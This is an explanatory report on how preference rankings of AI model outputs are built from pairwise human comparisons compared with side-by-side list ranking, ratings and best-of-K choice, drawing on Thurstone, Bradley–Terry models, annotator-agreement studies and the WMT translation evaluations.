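# How Preference Rankings Are Built from Pairwise Human Comparisons, and How Ranking Many Outputs Side by Side Differs

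## Pairs, lists and scores: what is being collected and what is being ranked

Preference ranking means ordering an AI model's outputs by how much people like them. An output is a text, image or other product that the model gives in reply to a prompt, and an annotator is anyone who judges outputs, whether a paid labeller, a researcher or an ordinary user. There are two main ways to produce a ranking. One annotator can rank several outputs side by side, or annotators can compare outputs two at a time and a statistician can compute a ranking from their answers.

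Developers use many of these judgements to train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a numerical score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a limited number of outputs, and developers adjust the network until the outputs people preferred tend to score higher than the alternatives. The network's scores then replace human judgements while another model trains to produce outputs that score well. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did this with simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. Their answers covered less than 1% of what the agent did in training, and the reward model scored the rest.

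A reward model can also pick outputs without further training. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had a language model write 64 answers to each instruction and kept the one with the highest score. Human judges preferred a single unselected answer to a reference model's answer 33.9% of the time. They preferred the selected answer 45.1% of the time when the reward model had learned from pairwise choices, which GPT-3.5-Turbo had made in place of people. Some newer methods don't use a separate reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), developers adjust the language model directly from the preference data. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes the reward function in DPO as only implicit.

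People collect human preferences because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert adds in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. He also warns that the "chosen" answer in such data is only better than the alternatives shown with it, and that all of them may be wrong.

### Four ways to record a judgement

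Suppose a model gives four outputs, A, B, C and D, to one prompt, and an annotator who thought carefully would rank them B, D, A, C. The annotation format determines how much of that ranking ends up in the data.

| Format | What the annotator does | What goes on record | Ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Sees two outputs, say A and B, and picks the better | B over A | 1 |
| Side-by-side ranking | Sees all four and puts them in order | B, D, A, C | 6 |
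| Best-of-K choice (here K = 4) | Sees all four and picks only the best | B over A, C and D | 3 |
| Rating | Gives each output a number from 1 to 7 | B 6, D 5, A 5, C 2 | 5, because D and A tie |

In general K outputs make K(K − 1)/2 pairs. A full ranking settles all of them and a best-of-K choice settles K − 1.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone's *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* (1931) shows that ranking four items in the order B, D, A, C yields six judgements (B over D, B over A, B over C, D over A, D over C, A over C), which a researcher can tabulate "as though he had made them separately". Someone who makes six separate comparisons can contradict himself by preferring A to B, B to C and then C to A. Such a cycle breaks transitivity, the property that if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A is preferred to C. A ranked list cannot contain a cycle, so its six pairs are always consistent,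 whatever the annotator would have answered pair by pair. The six judgements can look identical in a data file whichever way they were collected.

Researchers still make this conversion routinely. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts ranked three research reports, and the researchers split each ranking into three pairs by assuming transitivity. The review *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes splitting longer rankings into pairs as common practice in training reward models.

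A best-of-K choice takes less effort but leaves most of the order unknown. Image generators such as Midjourney offer this kind of choice when they show a user several images for each prompt. According to Lambert, companies of this kind use the record of which image the user selected to train their models. In the example above, the record would show that B won, but not whether D is better than C.

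Ratings show how good each output is, which the other formats do not. Four outputs rated 2, 2, 1 and 1 are all poor, but comparing them with each other would not reveal this. However, ratings order outputs only where the numbers differ, and that order may not match what people choose directly. Bansal and colleagues collected both kinds of judgement on 500 pairs of outputs and found that they matched in only 40.6% of cases. In about 45% of cases one format gave a tie and the other a winner, and in 14.2% the two gave opposite winners. These figures probably overstate the effect of the format, because people also disagree when they use the same one. One annotator's pairwise choices agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting it as half a match when only one side gave a tie. By the same rule, ratings and direct choices agree about 63% of the time.

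Pairwise comparisons can also record more than which output won. Many interfaces offer a tie, or a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Such a scale yields a single number, like a rating, but the number describes how the two outputs compare, not how good either one is. Without such an addition, neither a pairwise comparison nor a full ranking records how strong a preference is or why it was held, a gap that *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) finds in both formats.

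In this report, side-by-side ranking means that one annotator sees three or more outputs together and puts them in order. In industry, "side by side" very often means only two outputs. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) use it for two translations of the same text in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, and mention that "pair-wise annotation" is the more common name. The side-by-side screen in *TECCI* (2026) shows two edited images and an "Equally Good/Bad" button. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023), however, raters in a side-by-side evaluation scored each of three outputs from 1 to 5 and then chose the best, which combines rating with best-of-3 choice.

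### Three things that go by the name "ranking"

"Ranking" is an even looser word. Bansal and colleagues use it for a choice between two outputs. It can also mean an order that one person wrote down, an order computed from many separate comparisons, or the order of outputs sorted from highest to lowest reward model score.

An order computed from pairwise comparisons need not match anyone's opinion, and it can reverse the majority's answer on a particular pair. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), Thurstone asked 266 students at the University of Chicago which offence was more serious in each of the 171 possible pairs of nineteen offences. When comparing homicide and rape, 56% chose homicide. But the scale he computed from all the answers put rape at the top, because it also used the comparisons of each with the other seventeen offences. Thurstone allowed that the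 discrepancy might be due to unreliable data.

A reward model's order is a further step removed from the annotators' judgements because it extends to outputs that no annotator has seen. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo points in chess, because the difference between two scores estimates the probability that a person would choose one clip over the other. They use the Bradley–Terry model, in which that probability depends only on the difference. Because each output gets a single score, the order has no cycles, even if the judgements behind it had many. The order can also differ from an annotator's judgement of outputs in the training data, because developers fit the network to thousands of judgements at once and it cannot match them all.

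The items discussed so far have been outputs for one prompt, but public leaderboards rank whole models by pooling judgements over many prompts. A model can therefore rank above another and still lose to it often. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) describes systems that search documents and write answers from them. In its first batch of tests, human assessors clearly preferred one system to another, although it was ahead on only 13 of the 17 topics.

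Pooling comparisons into a ranking can hide much disagreement. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined 2,885 comparisons that both experts and crowdworkers had judged, with each group unanimous. The two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of them. Yet both groups' judgements produced the same ranking of the six models, because reversals in one direction largely cancelled reversals in the other. Luck and wide gaps between the models also helped keep the ranking stable. Jha estimates that on a leaderboard of ten models, changing the annotators would have a 0.86 probability of changing the rank of at least one model.

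Figures for agreement on individual comparisons and agreement on model rankings can look similar and are easy to confuse. In *FigmaEval*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had professional designers vote on pairs of interface designs by eleven AI models and compared the votes with scores from AI judges. The votes and scores agreed on 76.58% of individual comparisons, and the model rankings based on them had a Kendall's tau of 0.764. Tau runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one, so 0.764 means that roughly 88% of the pairs of models were in the same order in both rankings, which is considerably better than the agreement on individual designs.

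### Where paired comparison comes from

In the nineteenth century, psychologists asked people to compare weights and shades of grey. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) added a way to use such comparisons to measure things that have no physical scale, such as the quality of handwriting.

His starting point was that people are inconsistent. Show someone the same two specimens on different days and the answer may change. Thurstone therefore supposed that the impression an item makes fluctuates around a typical value, following a normal (bell-shaped) curve. If two items are far apart, the fluctuations hardly ever reverse the verdict. If they are close, reversals are common. The proportion of judgements that favour one item thus indicates how far apart the two are. In the simplest version, where every item fluctuates equally and independently, the distance is

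S₁ − S₂ = √2 · x₁₂

where S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the items and x₁₂ is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the observed proportion on a normal curve. Take a case from his study of offences: 90% of judges call crime A worse than crime B, and 55% call B worse than C. The formula puts A and B 1.81 units apart and B and C only 0.18, a tenfold difference, although no judge ever supplied a number. The unit is the spread of a single item's impressions, which Thurstone, in *The Measurement of Value*, later called "frankly subjective".

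Thurstone's theory fits one person who judges the same pair many times. To apply it to many people who each judge once, he had to assume that their impressions also follow a normal curve. He thought this was safe only if the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudice for or against particular features. The assumption is therefore doubtful if half the annotators like long answers and half like short ones.

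The inconsistency Thurstone started from is easy to find in judgements of AI outputs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons of chatbot replies after three days and preferred the same reply 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called a reply "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". These percentages are rough because there were only 75 comparisons, but people were more consistent when their first preference was stronger, as Thurstone's account predicts.

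### Why developers usually ask for comparisons

The usual argument for collecting comparisons instead of scores is that people use number scales differently. One annotator may give a 4 to an output that another would give a 5, but they can compare two outputs without sharing a scale. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to give than scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning.

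The best direct test comes from outside language models. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had fifteen experts, five for each of three kinds of Chinese painting, judge the same 150 paintings both by rating and by pairwise comparison. The experts agreed more closely on the order when they compared paintings in pairs. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The advantage held when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. But the comparisons gave positions in arbitrary units, so the researchers could say how good any painting was only by using the ratings on which experts agreed.

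The gain was smaller for translations. Song and colleagues measured agreement among professional translators with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.22 for Chinese to English and 0.23 for English to German when translators marked errors in one translation at a time, and 0.24 for both when they chose the better of two. It reached 0.36 for English to German when they marked errors with both versions in view, so seeing the alternative may help more than asking only for a choice.

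Some evidence counts against relying on comparisons alone. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took answers that language-model judges had ranked lower and rewrote them to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This flipped about 35% of the judges' pairwise choices but only 9% of the preferences implied by their absolute scores. The figures may not carry over to people, but a trivial difference could plausibly decide anyone's choice between two otherwise close answers. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that order alone is too little to learn from. In its experiments, models scored higher on preference when they learned from feedback on how much better one output was than another.

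Developers who want relative judgements still have to choose between pairs and lists. Lists take less work, since comparing twenty items in every possible pair requires 190 judgements. Hevner, in *An Empirical Study of Three Psychophysical Methods* (1930), tested whether ordering a list gives the same result as comparing pairs. She had 370 people judge twenty handwriting specimens in all 190 pairs, put the same twenty in a single order, and sort a larger set that included them into eleven graded piles, which is a form of rating. The scales from the pairs and the single orders matched almost perfectly, except that one was stretched by about 18% relative to the other. The scale from the piles curved away from both, partly because there were no piles beyond the end ones for the most extreme specimens.

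That result is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. Each specimen was one short phrase, the instructions named three criteria, and hundreds of people judged all of them. Answers from a language model can run to pages and differ in many respects, and often only a few people see each one. For outputs like these, when do separate comparisons and a single side-by-side ranking produce the same order, and what does a developer miss by choosing one or the other?

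## Choosing whether the annotator sees two outputs or many

Ranking outputs in a list takes less reading than comparing them in pairs. An annotator who judges every pair of four outputs separately reads the prompt six times and each output three times. One who ranks the same four in a list reads the prompt and each output once. With nine outputs, the separate comparisons require reading the prompt 36 times and each output eight times, while the list still requires reading each only once. For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked labellers to rank between four and nine outputs at a time.

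If the prompt has 300 words and each output 200, comparing all pairs of four outputs means reading 4,200 words, and ranking them means reading 1,100. For nine outputs the figures are 25,200 and 2,100. The saving is largest when the prompt is long and the outputs are short, as when people judge summaries of an article. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) gives this reason for showing labellers four options at once, which spreads the effort of reading and understanding the prompt.

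These counts make ranking a list look more efficient than it is, however, because nobody can rank nine long answers after reading each one once. Information theory gives a rough idea of the remaining work. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. There are K! ways to order K items (K × (K − 1) × … × 1), so a full ranking without ties carries at most log₂(K!) bits. That is 4.6 bits for the 24 orders of four outputs and 18.5 bits for the 362,880 orders of nine. An annotator who compares two outputs at a time therefore needs at least 19 comparisons in the worst case to order nine, even when all nine are on one screen.

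The table below adds two ways of judging a list that take less work than ranking it in full: best-of-K choice and best–worst scaling. In best–worst scaling, the annotator picks the best and worst items, so only the order of the items in between remains unknown.

| Format | Prompt readings (K = 4 / K = 9) | Output readings | Pairs settled | Most bits it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair separately | 6 / 36 | 12 / 72 | 6 / 36 | 6 / 36 |
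| Full ranking | 1 / 1 | 4 / 9 | 6 / 36 | 4.6 / 18.5 |
| Best–worst scaling | 1 / 1 | 4 / 9 | 5 / 15 | 3.6 / 6.2 |
| Best-of-K choice | 1 / 1 | 4 / 9 | 3 / 8 | 2 / 3.2 |

Best–worst scaling seems efficient for four outputs, since picking the best and worst determines the order within five of the six pairs. With nine outputs, those two choices determine the order within fewer than half of the pairs.

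### Why 36 pairs from one list are not 36 votes

A ranking of nine outputs produces 36 pairs but at most 18.5 bits of information, or about half a bit per pair, because many of the pairs follow from others by transitivity.

A perfectly consistent person who judged four outputs in six separate pairs would not supply more than 4.6 bits either, because only 24 of the 64 possible sets of answers fit an order and the other 40 contain a cycle. Separate comparisons are more informative only because real people sometimes give cyclic answers, which a ranked list cannot record. A cycle suggests that the outputs are close, that the annotator was careless or that different qualities decided different pairs.

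A single mistake also affects more pairs when outputs are ranked in a list. If an annotator misreads the best of nine outputs and puts it last, eight of the 36 pairs are wrong. In separate comparisons, the annotator would see that output eight times and would have to misread it each time to get all eight pairs wrong. An analyst who counts the 36 pairs from a list as independent votes will therefore be too confident in the result.

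*Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) takes a similar view of the trade-off. It recommends that every annotator compare every pair in almost all applications if cost is not a concern. One of its cheaper variants splits the texts into small groups, which may overlap, and has the judge rank each one. But its simulations count ranking a group as one call to the judge, the same as comparing a single pair, so they leave out the extra work of ranking.

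### Do people agree more on pairs or on lists?

Raw agreement figures favour pairs, but partly because luck helps more when there are only two options. Two people choosing at random agree half the time on a pair and a quarter of the time on the best of four. The usual correction is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

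In the 2019 OpenAI study, the researchers agreed with each other on the best of four outputs about 60% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reports that OpenAI researchers comparing summaries in pairs agreed 73% of the time. Correcting for chance removes the apparent advantage of pairs, giving 0.47 for the best-of-four choices and 0.46 for the pairs.

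The format may still make a difference, because the 2019 and 2020 figures come from different material. The 2019 figure covers judgements of how positive a text was as well as judgements of summaries, and most of the outputs came from a single model, so many were similar. The 2020 pairs came from several sources, including people, and some had an obvious winner. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, note that agreement among the 2020 researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest. After correction, the range is 0.30 to 0.60, so the choice of pairs alone could easily hide a real effect of the format. The 73% also has an uncertainty of four percentage points, so the corrected figure could be anywhere between 0.38 and 0.54.

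Training seems to have mattered more than the number of options. In 2019 the hired labellers picked the same option as the researchers only 38% of the time for positive text and 46% for summaries, or 0.17 and 0.28 when corrected for chance. Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and regularly told them how they were doing. Those labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, or 0.54 when corrected for chance.

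A fairer test would give the same people both formats. Gooding and colleagues came close with six trained annotators, who judged summaries of 500 documents in each of two set-ups. In the first, they picked the best of five summaries, and in the second, they ranked as many of the top summaries as they liked. The average κ for the choice of best summary was 0.59 in the first set-up and 0.46 in the second, and ranking took longer. Asking annotators to rank more summaries may therefore have made even their choice of the best one less reliable.

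But the ranking interface was new to the annotators, who had used the old one for six months. κ rose to 0.52 over the last 100 ranking tasks, so unfamiliarity probably explains part of the gap. Gooding and colleagues also found that agreement was related to how often annotators changed their top choice before submitting. A developer could record these changes as a sign of a hard decision, since the finished ranking doesn't show how hard it was.

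### How the other outputs change a judgement

The arithmetic so far depends on an annotator ranking A above B regardless of what else is on the screen. Consumer researchers have found many cases where people don't choose this way. In the best-known case, the decoy effect, adding an option that is clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B can make people more likely to choose A.

Something similar could happen with model outputs. Say answer A is short and correct, and answer B is thorough but has one mistake. An annotator finds them hard to compare. Then the annotator sees answer C, which is as thorough as B but has three mistakes. B is so clearly better than C that it may now look like the best of the three, even though A and B haven't changed. Alternatively, C might make the annotator more alert to mistakes, which would help A. In a list of nine, the annotator sees every pair alongside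 seven other outputs, any of which could affect the comparison in these ways.

There is good evidence that seeing another output alongside changes what annotators notice. When Song and colleagues tested ways of judging translations, the same three professional translators judged each translation in every format, so differences between people cannot explain the results. When two translations of the same Chinese text contained the same error, the translators marked the same words in both 26.8% of the time if they saw one translation at a time, and 67.5% of the time if they saw the two side by side. For English to German, the figure rose from 45.1% to 78.7%.

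Consistency also improved, though less, between translations that never appeared side by side, rising from 26.8% to 46.9% for Chinese-to-English translation. Seeing two versions may have taught the translators to spot certain errors more generally. This favours showing alternatives, but it also means that an annotator's judgement depends on which alternatives they see.

The order in which outputs are presented can also affect the choice. Bansal and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo choose between two answers, then repeated the question with the answers swapped. They recorded a tie if its choice changed, which happened in 47.1% of about 42,000 comparisons. People are probably less sensitive to order than that early model was, but it may still affect them. In Zhao and colleagues' study of Chinese paintings, individual annotators chose the painting labelled A in between 52.8% and 70.0% of comparisons.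 If the researchers assigned the labels at random, this would suggest a preference for one side.

Position bias is simple to correct with pairs because there are only two layouts, and a developer can use both. Four outputs have 24 layouts and nine have 362,880, so developers usually shuffle the outputs at random. Shuffling stops any one model from benefiting on average, but each individual ranking is as distorted as before.

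Long lists are also tiring. Even with only two translations on screen, Song and colleagues found the highest agreement on the shortest texts, and they suspect that weighing accuracy, style and other qualities all at once overloads people. Marking errors one by one may ease that burden, but they estimate that simply choosing between two translations is about a third cheaper than marking errors in one translation at a time.

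Language models also have trouble ranking lists. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) describes a test in which a model ordered the variables in a dataset by how interesting they were, 20 times. With five variables, the average Kendall's tau between two runs was 0.62 when the model wrote out the whole order and 0.85 when the researchers built the order from pairwise choices. With seven variables, the figures were 0.69 and 0.77. Part of the pairwise method's advantage comes from extra work, because comparing every pair of five items takes ten questions instead of one, and errors in separate answers tend to cancel out. The same would be true of people, so a developer with money for ten pairwise comparisons should weigh them against several complete rankings, not just one.

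### Ten campaigns of ranking translations

The longest trial of list ranking was in machine translation. The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT) ran an annual contest between translation systems and had people judge the results. According to a WMT chart, people ranked competing translations of single sentences in ten campaigns up to 2016. In the later campaigns, they usually saw five translations at a time, next to the original sentence and a human reference translation. WMT split each ranking of five into ten pairs and pooled the pairs to rank the systems.

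In 2016, 150 annotators spent 939 hours completing about 32,500 rankings, an average of 1 minute 44 seconds per ranking. For each one, they had to read seven versions of a sentence and put five of them in order.

*A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* (Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues, 2011) found much to criticise in the 2010 results, starting with how WMT corrected agreement for chance. The organisers had assumed that "better", "worse" and "tied" were equally likely, so two people would agree by chance a third of the time. But annotators gave each translation one of five ranks, so random clicking would produce a tie one time in five, and real annotators produced one 16.8% of the time. Using the real frequencies lowered chance-corrected agreement between annotators from 0.487 to 0.454. It fell to 0.403 after excluding comparisons with the human translation, which was one of the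 five items in some lists and nearly always did well.

Agreement also depended heavily on sentence length. Without the human translations, agreement was reasonable only for sentences of up to ten words, and half the sentences had at least 20. Bojar and colleagues therefore advised WMT to show fewer translations at once, at least for long sentences, or to split the sentences into shorter pieces.

An annotator ranking a list can give identical outputs different ranks. In one case, two systems had produced exactly the same Czech sentence, and the annotator gave one copy rank 2 and the other rank 5. When the same annotator ranked the translations again, the copies got ranks 5 and 4. Someone who saw only these two translations would surely have noticed that they were identical. In later years, WMT merged identical translations before showing them and then gave every system involved the same result.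 This also produced more comparisons from the same amount of work.

Because WMT chose the five translations at random, a system's score also depended partly on which translations it was compared with. The official score was the share of comparisons in which a system did at least as well as the other. A system that was often compared with the human translation would therefore probably lose more often. Across all languages, however, the correlation between how often this happened and a system's score was only −0.11. It was −0.43 in the English–German contest and +0.34 in the Spanish–English contest.

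The results could be confusing, as they were for two Czech systems, CU-Bojar and CU-TectoMT. In the 81 lists where annotators ranked both, CU-TectoMT ranked higher 37 times and CU-Bojar 29 times, with 15 ties. Yet CU-Bojar had the better official score, 65.6% to 60.1%. Either CU-TectoMT's other lists happened to contain less favorable rivals and sentences, or 81 lists were too few to tell which system was better.

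Bojar and colleagues compared CU-Bojar and CU-TectoMT directly on the 63 sentences from the five-output lists. Six people saw only the two systems' translations and could choose either one, call both fine or call both wrong. CU-Bojar won 125 of these judgements and CU-TectoMT won 118. The average κ between two people was only 0.41, and all six agreed on 24% of the sentences. This shows that switching from five outputs to two does not make people agree when they have different standards. Two of the judges were the systems' own developers, and one of them rejected 15 sentences that the other accepted.

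The winner could also change depending on what people were asked to do. In a separate test, readers answered yes-or-no questions about the content of translated passages, and CU-TectoMT came first. When a small group ranked translations of the same passages, CU-TectoMT was again among the lowest.

By 2016 WMT was testing a replacement for ranking called direct assessment, in which people rate one translation at a time. WMT (2016) reported that the results correlated highly with those from ranking for every language pair. Direct assessment also found statistically significant differences between nearly as many pairs of systems, although only the ranking data had extra comparisons from merging identical translations. The organisers had no trouble finding enough crowdworkers to rate translations into English. Direct assessment became the main method in 2017.

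WMT's experience shows that five-way ranking was laborious and often unreliable for individual sentences, and that another format could produce much the same overall order of systems. It does not show that lists ranked the systems wrongly, since the two methods would probably not have agreed so well if they had.

Some comparison remained. In one version of the 2018 evaluation, the same person rated every system's translation of a given text, which brought back some of the context that direct assessment was supposed to remove. WMT later had experts mark errors instead, and Song and colleagues improved that method by again putting two translations side by side.

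### Comparing groups instead of single outputs

In a newer approach, the annotator still chooses the better of two options, but each option is a group of outputs. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built a tool that sorts videos of a simulated robot into clusters of similar behaviour. The user picks two groups, removes any video that does not belong and says which group is better. The user never ranks the videos within a group, so this is not side-by-side ranking, but it also produces many pairs from one judgement.

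Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning used both this tool and ordinary pairwise comparison, for 21 minutes each, to teach a one-legged robot to move to the right. They produced 86.7% more pairs on average with groups. According to the researchers' formula for the correct answer, 10.8% of the pairs from groups were wrong, compared with 12.8% from ordinary comparisons. The robots trained on group data scored 60.9% higher, but with only ten participants that difference could be due to chance.

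Some participants' comments were less favorable to the group tool. The highest-scoring robot came from a participant using that tool, who still described ordinary comparison as "less cognitively demanding". The lower error rate may also be partly due to participants' freedom to choose what to compare. They found about a third of their comparisons themselves, and some of these may have been easier than the ones an algorithm would have picked.

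Pairs from groups took less effort to collect, but in the same paper's simulations each one was less useful for training. Kompatscher and colleagues replaced the human with a program and trained robots on six tasks. When an algorithm chose the groups, the program supplied about 1,209 pairs on average, compared with 400 from ordinary comparisons, and the robots did somewhat better, though not significantly so. When the researchers limited both methods to the same number of pairs, group comparison did significantly worse, with an average normalised score of −0.003 against 0.582 for ordinary comparison.

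The researchers had run into a related problem when turning group judgements into pairs. Preferring a group of five videos to a group of four implies 20 pairs. Training on all of them often left the robot stuck with mediocre behaviour, so the researchers used only as many pairs as there were videos in the larger group, here five. This fits the earlier argument about lists, because the 20 pairs come from a single judgement and are not 20 separate pieces of evidence.

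Choosing groups well made up for much of this. A third simulated user, which compared groups covering the whole range from bad to good behaviour, reached 0.920 with the same number of pairs. Its lead over ordinary comparison fell just short of statistical significance, and it chose its groups by looking at the true scores, which no real user could do.

### When ratings and choices disagree

Ratings avoid both the repeated reading and the influence of neighbouring outputs, because the annotator sees one output at a time. But they often imply a different order from pairwise choices. In the study by Bansal and colleagues described earlier, the two disagreed on nearly 60% of pairs of answers.

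Ratings and direct comparisons gave the same result for 40.6% of pairs. About 33% would match by chance, given how often each format produced each result, so κ is only 0.11. Ratings led to a tie in 40.8% of pairs, and annotators declared a tie in 30.9% of direct comparisons. Among pairs where both formats produced a winner, it was the same output about two-thirds of the time.

Different people did the two tasks, 13 crowdworkers in each, which adds to the mismatch. Chance differences between small groups of workers probably do not explain all of it, because the result varied by only about 1.6 percentage points when Bansal and colleagues repeated the calculation with different sets of three annotators per pair.

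They also tried a hybrid in which annotators saw two answers together but rated each from 1 to 7. The order implied by these ratings differed from the order implied by separate ratings in 58% of pairs. Because both sets of ratings used the same scale, the disagreement suggests that seeing the other answer affects how annotators rate. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also repeated the separate ratings to measure how much they vary from one round to the next.

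Bansal and colleagues think people pay attention to different qualities when rating answers than when comparing them, but their evidence is mixed. The abstract describes annotators who rated dense answers higher but preferred accurate ones in direct comparisons. In an example from the main text, however, the people comparing two answers preferred the dense one and found the other dull, while the people rating them marked the dense answer down. People may well weigh qualities differently in each format, but it is not clear that the difference has a consistent direction.

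How judges evaluate answers can still affect which reward model seems better. In the test described earlier, where a reward model trained on pairwise choices picked the best of 64 answers, the researchers also tried one trained on ratings. When human judges chose directly between the picks and a reference model's answers, selection by the choice-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and selection by the rating-trained model raised it by 5.3. When the judges rated the answers separately, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points, respectively. The choice-trained model no longer had a clear lead, though the difference between 4.3 and 5 is too small to mean much.

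Annotators can use a rating scale very differently. When people rated Chinese paintings for Zhao and colleagues, one gave the highest or lowest possible mark to 10% of the paintings and another to 81%, and annotators' average marks ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. In pairwise comparison, annotators differed instead in how often they chose ties, from never to 25.7% of the time, and those who chose ties more often agreed less with the group. Discouraging ties may therefore help when the aim is a clear order, but it risks forcing people to invent a preference.

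*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also found that people were faster and more consistent when they compared captions than when they rated them. The preferences implied by two raters' ratings matched 70% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair of raters. When raters chose between two captions for the same image, they agreed 80% to 100% of the time. The researchers left out pairs that a rater had rated equally, which probably removed many of the hardest cases and made ratings look better.

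A developer can combine ratings with comparisons. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) proposes a method that does this to find the best few items in a large set. Ratings can be cheaper and easier to collect, so they are useful for ruling out weak candidates. Comparisons can be far better at ordering the strongest ones.

The table below applies the same reasoning to the formats in this section.

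| Format | When it suits | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | Long outputs, close contests, or a need to detect inconsistent judgements | Repeated reading; show each pair in both orders across annotators |
| Full ranking of a short list | A long prompt with a few short outputs, when the lower places matter | Influence of neighbouring outputs; pairs from one list are not independent |
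| Best-of-K choice | Only the winner matters, or users are choosing anyway | Most of the order remains unknown |
| Best–worst scaling | About four outputs, when both good and bad examples are useful | The middle of a longer list remains unknown |
| Separate ratings | Many outputs to screen, or a need to know whether any of them is good | Ties, personal scales and a possible mismatch with direct choices |

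## Choosing which pairs to compare, and how many

A developer using pairwise comparisons has to choose which pairs people will judge. Asking about every pair is manageable for four outputs (6 judgements) but not for a hundred (4,950). Designs that need fewer judgements use a random selection of pairs, the pairs a sorting method requires, or whichever pair looks most informative given the answers so far.

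Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) write in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* that developers commonly generate a few outputs per prompt and have people label either one pair or every pair. They consider this a poor use of the budget because extra outputs are much cheaper to generate than to judge. They suggest generating more outputs and asking people to compare only the pairs most informative for training the model.

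### What any set of comparisons must contain

Comparisons can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each output and a line between any two outputs that someone has compared. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) write in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that a global ranking requires this graph to be connected, meaning that you can get from any dot to any other along the lines. Connecting K outputs takes at least K − 1 comparisons.

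Even many judgements may not determine a single ranking. Suppose annotators compare A with B 50 times and C with D 50 times, and A and C each win 40 times. The orders A, B, C, D and C, D, A, B fit these results equally well, and another thousand judgements of the same two pairs would not show which is right.

One comparison of B with C connects the graph. If B wins, the order is A, B, C, D, although B's place above C depends on a single answer. But the developer still can't fit Bradley–Terry scores. The usual method is to find the scores that make the recorded answers most probable. Since A and B have never lost to C or D, raising both their scores always makes those answers more probable, so the gap between the two pairs grows without limit.

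Fang and colleagues give the exact condition for finite scores, which Ford proved in 1957. However you divide the items into two groups, at least one item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. The example meets this condition if annotators compare B and C ten times and C wins three. If the comparisons don't meet it, the developer can add a penalty for extreme scores (regularization), which keeps the scores finite whatever the annotators answer. The size of the gap then depends partly on the penalty chosen.

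Choosing pairs at random can also leave some outputs uncompared. If a developer draws 40 of the 190 possible pairs among twenty outputs at random, there is about a 16% chance that at least one output appears in none of them. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *OpenDeepThink*, avoided this by giving each of twenty candidate programs four random opponents. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the programs and judged the pairs. The researchers then fitted penalised Bradley–Terry scores, because raw win rates would have favoured programs that drew weak opponents. Over 192 programming problems, the top-ranked program was correct on 72%, against 61% for a program picked at random. At least one of the twenty programs was correct on 83% of the problems, so 40 judgements per problem achieved about half of the possible gain over picking at random.

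### Sorting with human answers

Sorting saves judgements by using each answer to infer others. In binary insertion, the developer builds a ranked list one output at a time, comparing each new output with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on until only one place is left.

Take the earlier annotator, whose order is B, D, A, C:

1. Compare A with B. B wins, so the list is B, A.
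2. Compare C with A. A wins, so C goes last and the list is B, A, C.
3. Compare D with A, the middle output. D wins, so it belongs above A.
4. Compare D with B. B wins, so the list is B, D, A, C.

Four judgements have settled six pairs. Nobody compared B with C or D with C, because the other answers imply both results.

With nine outputs, adding the second takes one judgement, the third and fourth take at most two each, the fifth to eighth at most three each, and the ninth at most four. The total is at most 21, compared with 36 for judging every pair. A more complicated method, merge insertion, needs at most 19, the minimum given earlier. The saving grows with the number of outputs.

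| Outputs | Fewest judgements that connect them | Binary insertion, at most | Every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 9 | 8 | 21 | 36 |
| 20 | 19 | 69 | 190 |
| 100 | 99 | 573 | 4,950 |

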